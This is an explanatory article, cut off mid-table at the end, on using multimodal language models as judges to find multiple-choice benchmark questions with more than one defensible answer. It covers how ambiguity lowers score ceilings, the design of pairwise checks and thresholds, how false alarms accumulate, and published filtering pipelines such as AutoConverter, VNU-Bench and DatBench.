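# Using multimodal language models as judges to filter ambiguous benchmark questions before release

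## What makes a multiple-choice question ambiguous, and what it does to a score

Researchers compare AI models by scoring them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Many benchmarks for models that can take in pictures use multiple-choice questions about an image or a video, because a program can mark the answers by matching a letter. The marking is fair only if exactly one option is right. Not every question meets this condition, and checking thousands by hand is slow, so some benchmark builders now use an AI model to look for questions with a second right answer before they release the set.

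An item is one question together with its image or video, its options and a record of which option counts as correct. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes the text of an item as a question and a set of choices, one of which counts as the answer while the others should sound plausible but be wrong. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also includes the image, and defines an item as an image *v*, a question *q* and a set of options *C*. The answer key is the option in *C* that the benchmark counts as correct, and the distractors are the options it counts as wrong.

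These definitions describe how the benchmark awards points, not which options are actually correct. A co-correct distractor is a distractor that is also a defensible answer to the question as asked, and an ambiguous item is an item with at least one co-correct distractor. Such an item breaks the rule that a question should have exactly one correct option, which Balepur and colleagues take from a 1989 guide for exam writers.

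A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes text and images, and often video, as input and produces text. As a tested model, it receives an item without the answer key and picks an option. As a judge, it receives the item with the answer key marked and is instructed to decide whether the item is ambiguous. In a pairwise ambiguity check, the judge compares each distractor in turn with the answer key and decides whether the distractor could also be correct. A flag is a verdict that the item is ambiguous.

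### Co-correct distractors and three other faults

A good small example comes from Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Verse*, a benchmark built on pairs of videos that show a room before and after a change. Their filter aimed to drop items that offer, say, both "the cyan cup" and "the light blue cup". A viewer who sees the cup perfectly well still cannot know which of the two earns the point. (The language model in that filter read only the text of each item, so the example illustrates the fault and is no evidence that a multimodal judge can find it in a picture.)

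Published benchmarks also contain cruder cases. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reprints an item from LVBench, a benchmark on long videos, that asks which words appear on the screen. Options A and D are both "RACE TO RESCUE", but only D is marked correct. Another item, from a benchmark on video quality, asks how clearly a crowd appears and offers both "Poor" and "Very poor" without a criterion for choosing between them.

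Three other faults produce similar symptoms:

- The answer key is wrong. The photograph shows a blue cup, "blue" is among the options, and the benchmark credits "green".
- The question lacks a needed detail. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions no model can answer, gives the example "What is the object next to it?" for a picture in which several objects would fit.
- The image is too poor to settle the matter. The example in *MMOOC* is a question about the words on a sign that is too blurry to read.

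Older work on visual questions makes some of the same distinctions in different terms. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019) lists nine reasons why people disagree, with separate entries for a low-quality image, an answer that is absent from a good image, an ambiguous question, and synonyms such as "round" and "circular". *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) reserves "ambiguous" for cases where people are answering different underlying questions, and treats a lack of visual information as underspecification. Both works concern open questions, where people write their own answers, so two people who write "round" and "circular" agree in substance. If a multiple-choice item offers both words as separate options but credits only one, the other is a co-correct distractor.

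In practice, these faults overlap. A vague question can make two options correct, and a blurred picture can leave two options that nobody can rule out. Distinguishing the faults is still useful because a builder fixes a co-correct distractor by changing the distractor, a wrong answer key by changing the key, and the other two by changing the question or the picture. The frequency of each fault also matters. When Zhang and colleagues had people review 2,400 machine-converted items, 59% of the errors came from wrong answers in the original datasets, which changing the distractors would not have fixed.

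### Why hard distractors raise the risk

Zhang and colleagues name two aims for a multiple-choice item, correctness (exactly one right answer) and difficulty. These aims conflict because the closer a distractor is to the answer, the harder the item becomes and the more likely it is that both options are right. A builder could avoid a second right answer by writing absurd distractors, but then the item would test very little. If the answer is "cyan", "red" is clearly wrong and easy to rule out, while "light blue" forces a model to look harder but is nearly correct itself.

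AutoConverter gives a rough measurement of this effect for still images. Several copies of GPT-4o, in different roles, propose distractors meant to catch common mistakes. Another copy scores each item for correctness from 1 to 5, and a "refiner" rewrites the distractors of items that score below 4. On questions from MMMU, a set of exam and textbook questions with images, four fairly small models averaged 40.7% accuracy with the full system, and the mean correctness score was 4.69. Without the refiner, accuracy fell to 37.8% and correctness to 4.28. Judged by accuracy alone, the unrefined items would seem harder. Some of that added difficulty may be genuine, because a refiner can also soften distractors that were hard and plainly wrong, but the lower correctness score suggests that part of it came from items with more than one right answer. One weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the distractors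 and scored them.

The same experiment shows that questions can be made harder without becoming less sound. The full system's distractors were slightly harder and slightly sounder than the original human-written ones, which gave 41.8% accuracy and a correctness score of 4.59. The checking step seems to be the reason.

Distractors written by language models need that step more than most, because the models are instructed to write options that sound right. Zhang and colleagues print one question about what a painting focuses on. The keyed answer is the "idea of Manifest Destiny", the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to expand across the continent. AutoConverter supplied the distractor "focus on the sublime in nature" and recorded "Visually correct" as the reason for choosing it. A viewer could easily defend that option, and one of the original human distractors was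 nearly the same. MMLU-Pro, a text-only revision of a well-known knowledge test with extra distractors from a language model, also appears to have gained co-correct options in the process.

### What ambiguity does to a score

Suppose that a share *p* of a benchmark's items has two defensible options, the answer key and one co-correct distractor, and that every other item is sound. A perfect solver gets all the sound items right. On an ambiguous item it has no grounds for preferring either option, so it picks one at random and scores half the time. Its expected score is

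(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × ½ = 1 − *p*/2.

If 10% of items have two equally defensible options, a perfect solver will average 95%, because it has to guess which option the key marks as correct. It can score higher only by luck or by learning the habits of whoever wrote the key. An item with three defensible options lowers the average more, since the solver then matches the key a third of the time.

Other faults lower the score by different amounts. On an item with a wrong answer key, the perfect solver picks the true answer and scores nothing, so each such item lowers the score twice as much as an ambiguous one. If the image is too blurred to exclude any of four options, the solver has to guess and is right a quarter of the time.

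Real models choose between defensible answers systematically rather than at random, and one model may favour the wording that the key happens to use. If a share *p* of the items is ambiguous, and a model has accuracy *s* on the sound items and picks the answer key on a fraction *r* of the ambiguous ones, its score is (1 − *p*)*s* + *pr*. Two models with the same *s* can therefore differ by as much as *p*, or ten points when *p* is 10%, although a gap that wide would require one model to match the key every time and the other never. Random choices would usually produce a much smaller gap. On a benchmark of 1,000 items with 100 ambiguous ones, two models that solve every sound item and pick randomly between two defensible answers on the rest would typically finish about 0.7 points apart. Ambiguity also shrinks real differences. On the same benchmark, a gap of four points on the sound items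 becomes 3.6 overall if both models match the key equally often on the ambiguous ones.

Ambiguous questions matter little in a comparison between a model that scores 50% and one that scores 80%. But when the leading models score 93%, 94% and 95%, their order may depend on questions that have no single right answer, and a model that has answered every unambiguous question correctly still appears to have room to improve.

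Some evidence suggests that repairing items can change how models rank, though none of it isolates co-correct distractors. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators rework all 1,549 items of LVBench. The annotators found 19 unanswerable and changed the text of the correct answer in 20.5% of the other 1,530. Before the corrections, a model that answered directly from the video scored 84.1% on those 1,530 items, and a system that searched the video step by step scored 82.2%. After the corrections, the order reversed, with the direct model at 84.9% and the searching system at 86.3%. Piercy and colleagues present this as a measurement of the quality of the keys, not as evidence about rankings, and the annotators also changed questions and distractors.

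If 20.5% of the original keys had pointed to the wrong option, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored at most 79.5%, but the direct model scored 84.1%. The types of correction explain most of this discrepancy. The annotators moved the key to a different existing option in 94 items, about 6%. In the other 219, they chose an option whose text had been rewritten, and a model that picked the old version would often have been marked correct anyway.

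*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language-model judges to find items in text-only benchmarks that break rules for writing exam questions. It then removed items with two or more such errors from twelve benchmarks and re-ranked ten models. On the full sets, GPT-5 led with 87.8%, ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 86.5%. On the cleaner sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell to fourth. The shifts were larger than removing the same number of items at random would explain. But only one of the nineteen rules concerns items with more than one correct option, so other writing errors may account for most of the change in rankings.

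### How common co-correct distractors are

*MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct figure for images and video. Each item shows an image or a video and offers several short chains of events, only one of which should both match what is visible and make causal sense. GPT-4o wrote the valid chains and the distractors. Fifteen paid annotators then reviewed more than 10,000 candidate chains and discarded 12.4% of the visually correct ones because a distractor was "potentially valid" under some interpretation. If a benchmark kept ambiguous items at that rate, with one co-correct distractor in each, the formula would put its ceiling at 93.8%.

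That rate describes raw machine-written material before release, under a strict policy, and it counts chains, so a finished benchmark should do better. The rate also came from human reviewers, so it measures how much there was to find but not how much of it a model judge would have found.

The audit may have missed some ambiguous items. When Chen and colleagues gave 200 items to twenty graduate participants, accuracy on video was 82.6%, and they attributed 21.4% of the errors to ambiguous interpretation. That is nearly four percentage points of lost accuracy, though some of it could be due to participants carelessly reading unambiguous items.

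*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) audits POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image, and estimates that nearly one in ten questions has a wrong or ambiguous label. The estimate combines the two faults. One kind of unclear case is a dining table under plates. POPE has no distractors in the usual sense, so the estimate is more relevant to visual benchmarks in general than to questions with more than one correct option.

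### Counting the judge's mistakes

A judge that looks for ambiguous items can raise a false alarm, by flagging a sound item, or make a miss, by not flagging an ambiguous one. Precision and recall summarise these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous items that the judge flags.

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 are ambiguous. The judge flags 120 items, of which 80 are truly ambiguous, so it raises 40 false alarms and misses 20 ambiguous items. Its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. If the builder deletes every flagged item, the benchmark loses 40 sound items along with the 80 ambiguous ones. The remaining 880 items include 20 ambiguous ones, and the score ceiling rises from 95% to about 98.9%.

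All of these counts assume that someone knows which items are truly ambiguous, which people find hard to judge. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a text-only benchmark on British public health guidance, treats "multiple correct answers" as a separate fault, meaning that other options are equally valid. Two experts reviewed 150 questions and agreed on 81% of them, but because most of the questions were sound, they would have agreed on roughly 69% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.39. The experts found it especially hard to decide how much ambiguity a valid question may contain, and a third expert helped settle the disagreements. Chen and colleagues report a much higher value on a related measure, 0.82, for whether a distractor is definitely false. Their distractors were supposed to break a stated visual or causal rule, which probably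 makes the decision easier. When experts agree as little as they did on the health questions, a judge's measured precision and recall depend a good deal on which expert's verdicts are treated as correct.

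## Setting up the pairwise check

An item with four options has three distractors, so a pairwise ambiguity check needs three comparisons. The steps are:

1. Assemble the image or video, the question, the answer key and one distractor.
2. Ask the judge whether the distractor could also be a correct answer to the question.
3. Collect a label or a score, with a short reason.
4. Repeat for every other distractor.
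5. Combine the results, and flag the item if any distractor looks correct enough.

In symbols, let *v* be the image or video, *q* the question, *a* the answer key and *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ the distractors. The judge *J* gives each distractor a score

*s*ᵢ = *J*(*v*, *q*, *a*, *d*ᵢ),

and a higher score means that the judge considers *d*ᵢ more likely to be a second right answer. The builder chooses a threshold *t* and flags the item if

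max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) ≥ *t*.

The rule uses the largest score because one co-correct distractor is enough to make an item ambiguous. An average would dilute that distractor's score with the low scores of the others.

A yes-or-no verdict fits the same formula, with yes as 1, no as 0 and a threshold of 1. The formula also works with three labels, such as "distinct" (0), "unsure" (0.5) and "co-correct" (1). With these values, a threshold of 1 keeps the unsure cases and a threshold of 0.5 flags them.

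### A worked example

A photograph shows a woman in a red coat at a market stall. She is carrying a brown paper bag, and oranges are visible at the top of it. The question is "What is the woman in the red coat holding?" The answer key is "a paper bag", and the distractors are "a bag of oranges", "an umbrella" and "a phone". For each distractor, the builder sends the judge the photograph and an instruction such as this one:

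> You have an image, a question about it, the keyed answer and one other option. Could the other option also be a correct answer to the question as asked? Give a one-sentence reason based on what is visible, then a score from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (as correct as the keyed answer).

Suppose the judge returns these invented scores. "A bag of oranges" gets 0.85, because the oranges are in plain view. "An umbrella" gets 0.05, because there is none in the picture. "A phone" gets 0.30, because the bag covers most of her left hand. The largest score, 0.85, is above the threshold of 0.6, so the judge flags the item. A rule based on the average score, 0.40, would not have flagged it.

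The words "to the question as asked" matter because a judge that checks only whether an option matches the picture would wrongly flag "a red coat", which is in the photograph but is not something the woman is holding. The distinction is harder to make when a question asks for the "best" or "main" answer, because a distractor can be true and relevant without being the best option.

### The closest published version

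In *VNU-Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied almost exactly this procedure to multiple-choice questions about news videos. Each question draws on several outlets' reports of the same event, and GPT-5 wrote most of the draft questions. For each comparison, the judge receives the transcripts, eight frames from each video, the question, all four options, the answer key and the one alternative being checked. The judge returns a "severity" between 0.0 and 1.0, and the highest of the three severities becomes the question's score.

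In the prompt, a severity of up to 0.2 means that the alternative is clearly incorrect, 0.3 to 0.5 that it is somewhat ambiguous but leans incorrect, 0.6 to 0.9 that it is potentially correct or very ambiguous, and 1.0 that it is as correct as the key.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-30B acted as judges. An earlier test had removed 828 of the 6,374 draft questions because a model could answer them from a single video. The ambiguity check then removed 637 of the remaining 5,546, or 11.5%. The paper does not give the severity threshold for counting a question as ambiguous or explain how the three judges' scores were combined. Other benchmark builders could therefore reuse the prompt but could not reproduce the whole filter.

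Human reviewers later rejected about 40% of the 4,134 items that had passed every automatic check. They could reject an item for having a second defensible option, but also for unnatural wording or a poor match to the intended question type. The 40% figure therefore does not show how many ambiguous items the judges missed, but it is a reason not to release items on the judges' approval alone. The paper also states that the judges would not be among the tested models, yet the judges Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B appear in its results.

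The videos last 3.65 minutes on average, so eight frames amount to about one every 27 seconds. If a distractor describes something that happens between two frames and the transcript does not mention it, the judge has no evidence that it is true. More frames would help, but each comparison would take more compute.

### One call per distractor or one for the whole item

Separate calls keep the judge's task narrow and show which distractor caused the flag. The drawback is that the images must be sent to the judge again for every distractor. If all three of Liu and colleagues' judges compared every pair in 5,546 items, that took about 50,000 calls, three times as many as one call per item for each judge.

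A single call also shows the judge how fine a distinction the item is meant to test. "Blue" is a fair description of a navy jacket when the other options are "red" and "green", but perhaps not when they are "sky blue" and "turquoise". Liu and colleagues keep this advantage by showing all four options in each call while asking about only one. They report no comparison with a single-call version, so the case for separate calls is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

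In Zhang and colleagues' image-based AutoConverter system, reviewer models check the proposed distractors before the system assigns an overall correctness score from 1 to 5. The reviewer sees the image and the correct answer, decides whether someone could interpret each distractor as correct, and suggests a change if so. One call can therefore produce several separate verdicts. The output is written advice, which suits a system that rewrites distractors but gives a benchmark builder no number to compare with a threshold.

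A single call is riskier when it has to check many things besides ambiguity. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) uses a long rubric to assess questions about medical images. The rubric has a required criterion for a single correct option, a two-point penalty if more than one option is reasonably correct, and a weight of three or four points for plausible distractors. If a builder adds up points like these, good marks elsewhere can offset the penalty for a second correct option. A separate verdict on ambiguity avoids this problem.

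### Labels, scales and reasons

Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to process, but the wording of the prompt determines how strict the filter is. In *SpaceDG*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tell their judge to answer "DROP" if there is any plausible ambiguity and "KEEP" otherwise. A builder who finds this too strict has to rewrite the prompt and rerun every item, whereas a builder who has stored scores from the judge can change the threshold instead.

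A judge may give 0.7 to one distractor and 0.8 to another when there is no real difference between them. A short scale with a description for each level makes this less likely. Each level should also cover only one kind of problem. In Liu and colleagues' scale, the range from 0.6 to 0.9 covers both a distractor that is probably right and one that is very unclear to the judge. A benchmark builder might want to remove the first and have a person review the second.

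For visual items, it may help to define the levels by what the judge can see. *Beyond Frame Selection* (2026) does this in a prompt that checks candidate answers to video questions. Level 2 requires clearly visible key evidence, level 1 covers partial or indirect clues, and level 0 means no relevant clue is visible. The prompt was written to help a model answer questions, but the scale could also be used to filter a benchmark.

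Liu and colleagues prompt the model only for a score, but adding a reason takes little extra effort and helps whoever has to deal with the flag. A person can check "Oranges are visible at the top of the bag" against the photograph in seconds. *RSVideo* (2026), a benchmark on satellite and aerial video, lets a model flag ambiguous wording and duplicated options but leaves every decision to the question's writer, who would find a score alone of little use.

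The position of the reason also matters, because language models produce text in order and a reason that follows the verdict cannot influence it. Zhou and colleagues' output format puts the decision before the reason. *CoVEBench* (2026), which uses a judge to score edited videos, has the judge set out its visual reasoning before it answers. The order probably matters less for models that already reason before writing the visible reply.

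### Showing or hiding the answer key

The answer key shows the judge how the writer understood the question. If the key to "What is on the table?" is "a teapot", the writer wanted an object and not, say, a tablecloth. The judge also doesn't have to solve the question itself, which is useful when the question is hard. But a judge given the official answer may look less carefully for a second one.

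The judge may also accept a wrong key, because the question "could this distractor *also* be correct?" assumes that the key is right. For example, if a blue cup is keyed as "green", the judge may flag the distractor "blue" even though the key is wrong. *DatBench* (2026) addresses this by giving its judge separate fields for a wrong answer and an ambiguous question. It is not a pairwise check, however, because the judge's prompt includes the image, the question and the recorded answer but no distractors.

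The judge can assess each option separately, without seeing the answer key. The verifier in *Beyond Frame Selection* also assesses one candidate answer at a time. The benchmark builder then flags any item with more than one well-supported option. If the judge finds no support for the keyed answer but plenty for one distractor, the key is probably wrong.

Another way to hide the answer key is to show the judge two options without revealing which one is marked correct. The judge in *CoVEBench* may answer "A", "B" or "A and B", and an ambiguity filter can flag the questions that get "A and B". Both methods depend on the judge being able to answer the question, so its mistakes on difficult items will look like faults in the benchmark.

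*ZoomGain* (2026) describes a less direct test for questions about small details in images. Several models answer each question with the options in view, and if they don't pick the key often enough, the builders replace or remove the problematic distractors. This catches distractors that models pick instead of the key, but it can miss a co-correct distractor that they pick less often. The models are asked for only one letter, not whether a second option is also correct.

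Items with "none of the above" as the key need different handling, because a correct distractor makes that key wrong instead of giving the item two correct answers. In Wei and colleagues' M³-Verse, 20.6% of the questions are of this kind, with "No correct option is listed" in place of the right answer. *MMOU* (2026), a benchmark on long videos with sound, made the same kind of substitution in 2,000 of its test questions. The simplest solution is to run the pairwise check before the substitution, while the original answer is still there to compare with.

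### Fixed or swapped order

A judge's verdict may depend on which option comes first. To test for this, a builder can run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the options the second time. This works best when the answer key is hidden from the judge, because the prompt then doesn't mark either option as correct.

*EXCISE* (2026) uses a similar precaution in a text-only study of distracting sentences in medical questions. A model reads a candidate sentence and names the answer options that the sentence points to, once with the options in the order A, B, C, D and once in reverse. The sentence has to pass both times. In an ambiguity filter, the equivalent rule would flag a distractor if it were flagged in either order.

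A builder who cares more about keeping sound items could require a flag in both orders, or average the two scores. Disagreement between the orders suggests that the judge's verdict on the distractor is unreliable, so the builder could treat it as "unsure".

### Keeping or flagging the unsure cases

A judge model may give an uncertain verdict because the picture is blurred, the question is vague, or the subject is too hard for the model. Only the first two are faults in the item. If the builder flags every item with an uncertain verdict, the filter catches more ambiguous items but also discards sound ones that are too hard for the model. Keeping these items saves the sound ones but lets more ambiguous ones through.

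Published filters differ in how they handle uncertain cases. Zhou and colleagues drop them, and the prompt in *DatBench* instructs the judge to prefer discarding a valid hard example to keeping a bad one. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026), a text-only study, uses the labels "distinct", "co-correct" and "unsure" and keeps the unsure cases.

The cost of replacing an item is a reasonable guide. Zhou and colleagues generate questions automatically from 3D reconstructions of rooms and have a training set of 971,090, so another question costs them very little. A replacement costs more for a builder who pays people to watch an hour of video for every few questions. *CoVEBench* removes the choice by forbidding "cannot be determined" as an answer. That may suit a scoring task, but in a filter it would force the judge to guess on the items that most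 need a second look.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of the distractors that are really wrong. That sounds accurate, but a sound item with three distractors passes only if the judge clears all three. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of this is 0.97³, or 91.3%, so the judge flags 8.7% of sound items. In general, if *f* is the false-alarm rate per pair and *k* the number of distractors, the rate per item is

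1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Distractors per item | Sound items flagged if *f* is 3% | *f* needed to flag only 5% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 24% | 0.57% |
| 25 | 53% | 0.2% |

All three rows describe real formats. Four options are standard, and *MMOU* gives each question nine distractors written by GPT-5.2. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require several steps of searching through video, has 25 distractors per question. Both benchmarks relied on human reviewers or annotators to catch ambiguous questions, so the percentages are projections for a judge with this error rate, not measurements of either benchmark. Such a judge would raise about 4,800 false alarms on a benchmark the size of *MMOU*, assuming 20,000 sound questions with nine distractors each.

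Precision drops sharply as the number of distractors grows. In the earlier invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 were ambiguous and the judge caught 80 of them. With three distractors per item and a 3% false-alarm rate per pair, the judge would also flag about 79 of the 900 sound items, so only about half of its flags would be right. With nine distractors, it would flag about 216 sound items, and precision would fall to 27%.

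The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misreads the photograph, it may get several distractors wrong at once, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer items. If the mistakes always occur together, the false-alarm rate per item stays at 3% however many distractors there are. If they never coincide, the rate reaches 9% with three distractors and 27% with nine. The figures that assume independence are therefore close to the worst case, and a builder can find the true rate only by checking a sample.

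Swapping the order adds another chance of error for each distractor. If the two calls err independently, a 3% error rate per call can rise to 5.9% per pair when a flag in either order counts, or fall to 0.09% when the builder requires a flag in both. But two calls to the same judge about the same picture will often repeat the same mistake, which moves both rates closer to 3%.

Extra comparisons also make the judge look slightly better at finding ambiguous items than it is. The judge can miss the distractor that is also correct, wrongly flag another one, and still get credit for flagging the item. A builder who rewrites the flagged distractor will leave the real fault in place. This is a good reason to keep the score for every pair, not only the largest.

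### Filters that check something narrower

Several published filters are described as checking for ambiguity but test for something other than a distractor that is also correct. Zhou and colleagues' KEEP/DROP judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives an image, a description of a target object and descriptions of other objects of the same category in that image. It then decides whether the target's description fits only one object. If a room has two wooden chairs, "the wooden chair" should fail.

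This check catches questions that lack a needed detail. It does not catch a question that clearly identifies one chair but has two right answers, because the judge isn't given the options. The judge also works from the clean image, while the benchmark shows the same scenes with blur, haze and other damage. A description that depends on a thin stripe could pick out one object in the clean image but fail to do so in the blurred one.

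Zhou and colleagues use geometry to keep co-correct options out. For some direction questions, they divide the space around the viewer into eight sectors of 45 degrees. If the true direction is within three degrees of a boundary, they don't allow the neighbouring sector as a distractor, because it would be almost right. *AgentVQA* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions about where something is on the screen. A script confirms that each distractor's coordinates fall outside the box around the correct target, and people then review a subset. When the builder knows the exact positions, a rule like this takes less compute and is more dependable than a judge, but it can't check the options for a non-spatial question, such as what a woman is holding.

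The text-only filter in M³-Verse gives a model the question, all the options and the key in a single call, and the model outputs "Keep" or "Filter out" with no explanation. Wei and colleagues instruct it to consider only whether the options are unclear and to disregard visual aspects, the wording of the question and the correctness of the key. This is sensible because a text-only model would otherwise have to guess about the scene, but it limits the filter to overlaps that are apparent from the words alone, such as "cyan" and "light blue".

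*VQArt-Bench* (Alfarano, Venturoli and Negueruela del Castillo, 2025), a benchmark on paintings, places a judge at the end of a chain of four models. The first three choose a topic, write an open question and turn it into a multiple-choice item. The judge must ensure that the item is "unambiguously answerable from the image", not trivial, on topic and well written. The paper gives no prompt, scale or threshold for this step, and does not make clear whether the judge sees the painting or only text about it.

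One item that passed asks for a likely profession of the people in a picture. The options include street performers, circus performers and members of a theatre troupe. Costumes and scenery may not be enough to tell these apart, and the word "likely" makes each easier to defend. Alfarano and colleagues had experts review a quarter of the items and report that over 98% were free of hallucinations, meaning details with no basis in the image. This review checked whether the questions fit the pictures, so an item can pass it and still have two right answers.

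In *Keep It in Mind*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compare the meanings of the options with an entailment test. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For a benchmark on video from body-worn cameras, they use a small language model to estimate the probability that the answer entails a distractor and the probability that the distractor entails the answer. They reject the distractor if either value reaches 0.7. They also compare the distractors with each other and rewrite overlapping ones for up to three rounds.

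If the answer entails the distractor, the distractor is true whenever the answer is, so the item probably has two defensible answers. For example, "The cup is on the wooden table" entails "The cup is on the table". If the distractor entails the answer, the distractor can still be false. When the answer is "The cup is on the table", the distractor "The cup is on the table beside the lamp" is wrong if there is no lamp. Wang and colleagues still reject such distractors, which makes some sense because a test-taker who knows that only one option can be right could rule out the longer sentence without watching the video.

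The larger gap is that two options with different meanings can both be true of the same image. *KNIGHT* (2026), a text-only paper on generating questions, rejects a question with a similar problem, "Which are prime numbers?" with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5, because 2 and 3 are both correct. An entailment test would miss this because neither number entails the other. Filters that remove near-duplicate options would also miss it, including the one that *NarrativeTrack* (2026) applies to questions about people and objects in videos.

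In the market photograph, neither "a paper bag" nor "a bag of oranges" entails the other, because a paper bag can hold other things and many bags of oranges are made of plastic or net. Wang and colleagues' test should therefore give low values in both directions and keep the distractor. The judge has to see the picture to find out that the woman is holding both.

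## Choosing a threshold and deciding what happens to flagged questions

The benchmark builder can delete a flagged question, repair it, or send it to a person who decides. This choice affects how strict the threshold should be. A false alarm removes a sound question if the builder deletes everything flagged, but takes only a few minutes of someone's time if a person looks at the question first.

### How AutoConverter's scores compared with human verdicts

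AutoConverter, which writes distractors for existing image questions, uses GPT-4o as its judge. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe the judge's task as measuring how similar each distractor is to the correct answer, but the task in the prompt is closer to an ambiguity check. The judge receives the question with its image and marked answer key, and must decide whether any distractor could also be correct. It must also treat the key as correct, regardless of its own assessment.

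A high score from the judge is good, unlike a high severity score in *VNU-Bench*. AutoConverter converted 9,450 questions, and six doctoral students then checked all 1,299 that scored below 5 and a random 1,101 of those that scored 5, for a total of 2,400.

| Score | Meaning in the prompt | Items | Sound, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several options are equally valid | 103 | 51% |
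| 2 | A distractor could be equally correct | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | A distractor could be partly correct | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | Distractors are mostly wrong | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | Distractors are all clearly wrong | 8,151 | 95% |

About half of the items with the lowest scores were sound, compared with 95% of those with the highest. A builder who deleted every item with a score of 1 or 2 would therefore lose roughly one good question for every bad one removed. The difference between a 1 and a 2 also seems to mean nothing in practice.

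One likely reason is that the judge had already scored these items more than once. AutoConverter's refiner rewrites an item's distractors for up to three rounds to raise its score to 4, so the 664 items that ended below 4 are those that still scored low after rewriting. Rewriting had probably fixed many of the easy cases, leaving a higher share of items that the judge scored wrongly. Low scores on first drafts might be right more often.

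Wrong answer keys account for 59% of the errors, so only about 177 of the 432 faulty items that Zhang and colleagues removed had a fault that AutoConverter introduced, such as a co-correct distractor. Even if all 177 scored below 4, they would make up only 27% of the items in that range. The judge's precision for co-correct distractors is therefore lower than the table suggests.

Items that score 5 can also be faulty. If 5% of the 8,151 top-scoring items are faulty, that is about 408 items, more than the roughly 379 faulty items at all lower scores combined. Nobody reviewed 7,050 of the top-scoring items before they went into VMCBench, the finished benchmark of 9,018 questions. At the same error rate, about 350 of them would be faulty, or nearly 4% of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AutoConverter's mistakes account for two percentage points of the 5% error rate. Human experts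 who took the test scored 91.7%, and about a quarter of their errors were on ambiguous, unanswerable questions, which is also roughly 2% of their answers.

### Repairing the distractors

The refiner uses the judge's explanation and suggestions to revise the question. It is instructed to keep the answer key, leave the good distractors alone, and replace the faulty ones without making the question easier. The judge then scores the new version. For the market photograph, the refiner might replace "a bag of oranges" with "a wicker basket", which is wrong, but ruling it out still requires looking at what the woman is holding.

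In the ablation described earlier, items made by simply asking GPT-4o for three distractors had a mean correctness score of 4.59. Items made by searching for difficult distractors scored 4.28 without the refiner and 4.69 with it. The search therefore seems to have made the items less sound than a plain request would, and the refiner more than made up for this. The finished items were also harder than the plain ones, with the four tested models averaging 40.7% accuracy on them against 46.0%.

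However, part of that improvement is built into the method. The loop stops when the judge gives a score of 4 or higher, so the average score rises whenever the refiner satisfies the judge, even if the items are no better. The annotators saw only finished items, so their verdicts are evidence of the quality of those items, but not of how many ambiguous drafts the refiner fixed.

Repair can also hide a wrong answer key. In the earlier example of a blue cup keyed as "green", the judge may flag the distractor "blue", and the refiner may then replace it with "red". The item then has no right answer, but the judge can still give it a 5 because every distractor is clearly wrong. A builder can avoid this by checking the keys of flagged items before changing any distractors.

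People can also repair faulty questions by hand. Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) revised seven Japanese sets of image questions this way for *JAMMEval*, without a judge model. Some sets had fewer than 100 questions, so deleting every faulty one would have left too few for a stable score. They clarified vague questions, corrected answers, and wrote new questions about the same image when small changes were not enough. They still dropped some items, and the total fell from 1,925 to 1,592.

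On Heron-Bench, a set about Japanese culture, the average spread between repeated runs of the same model fell from 2.0 to 0.6 percentage points, even though the revised set had fewer questions. On CVQA-JA, the only multiple-choice set, it fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. These figures reflect every kind of repair, and most of the questions ask for a short written answer, so they provide little evidence about co-correct distractors. The project does show that repairs need their own check, because a second group of annotators reviewed the revised items and corrected mistakes that the first round had introduced.

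### Deleting flagged items in DatBench

DatBench deletes flagged questions instead of repairing them. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, 2026) built it from 33 existing datasets and had far more questions than they needed. They first ran 27 small models (1 to 10 billion parameters each) and picked out the questions that all 27 got wrong. GPT-5.2 then judged those questions with access to the answer key, and the builders deleted any it marked as ambiguous, wrongly keyed or too low in resolution.

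This pre-screen saves a great deal of computation, because only about 20,400 of the roughly 470,000 items (4%) went to the judge. The judge rejected roughly 14,500 of these (71%), or about 3% of all items, but the share removed varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset or group | Items | All 27 models failed | Deleted | Share of all items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro (charts) | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |
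| MMMU-Pro (exam questions) | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |
| Spatial reasoning | 8,462 | 4,153 | 3,560 | 42.07% |

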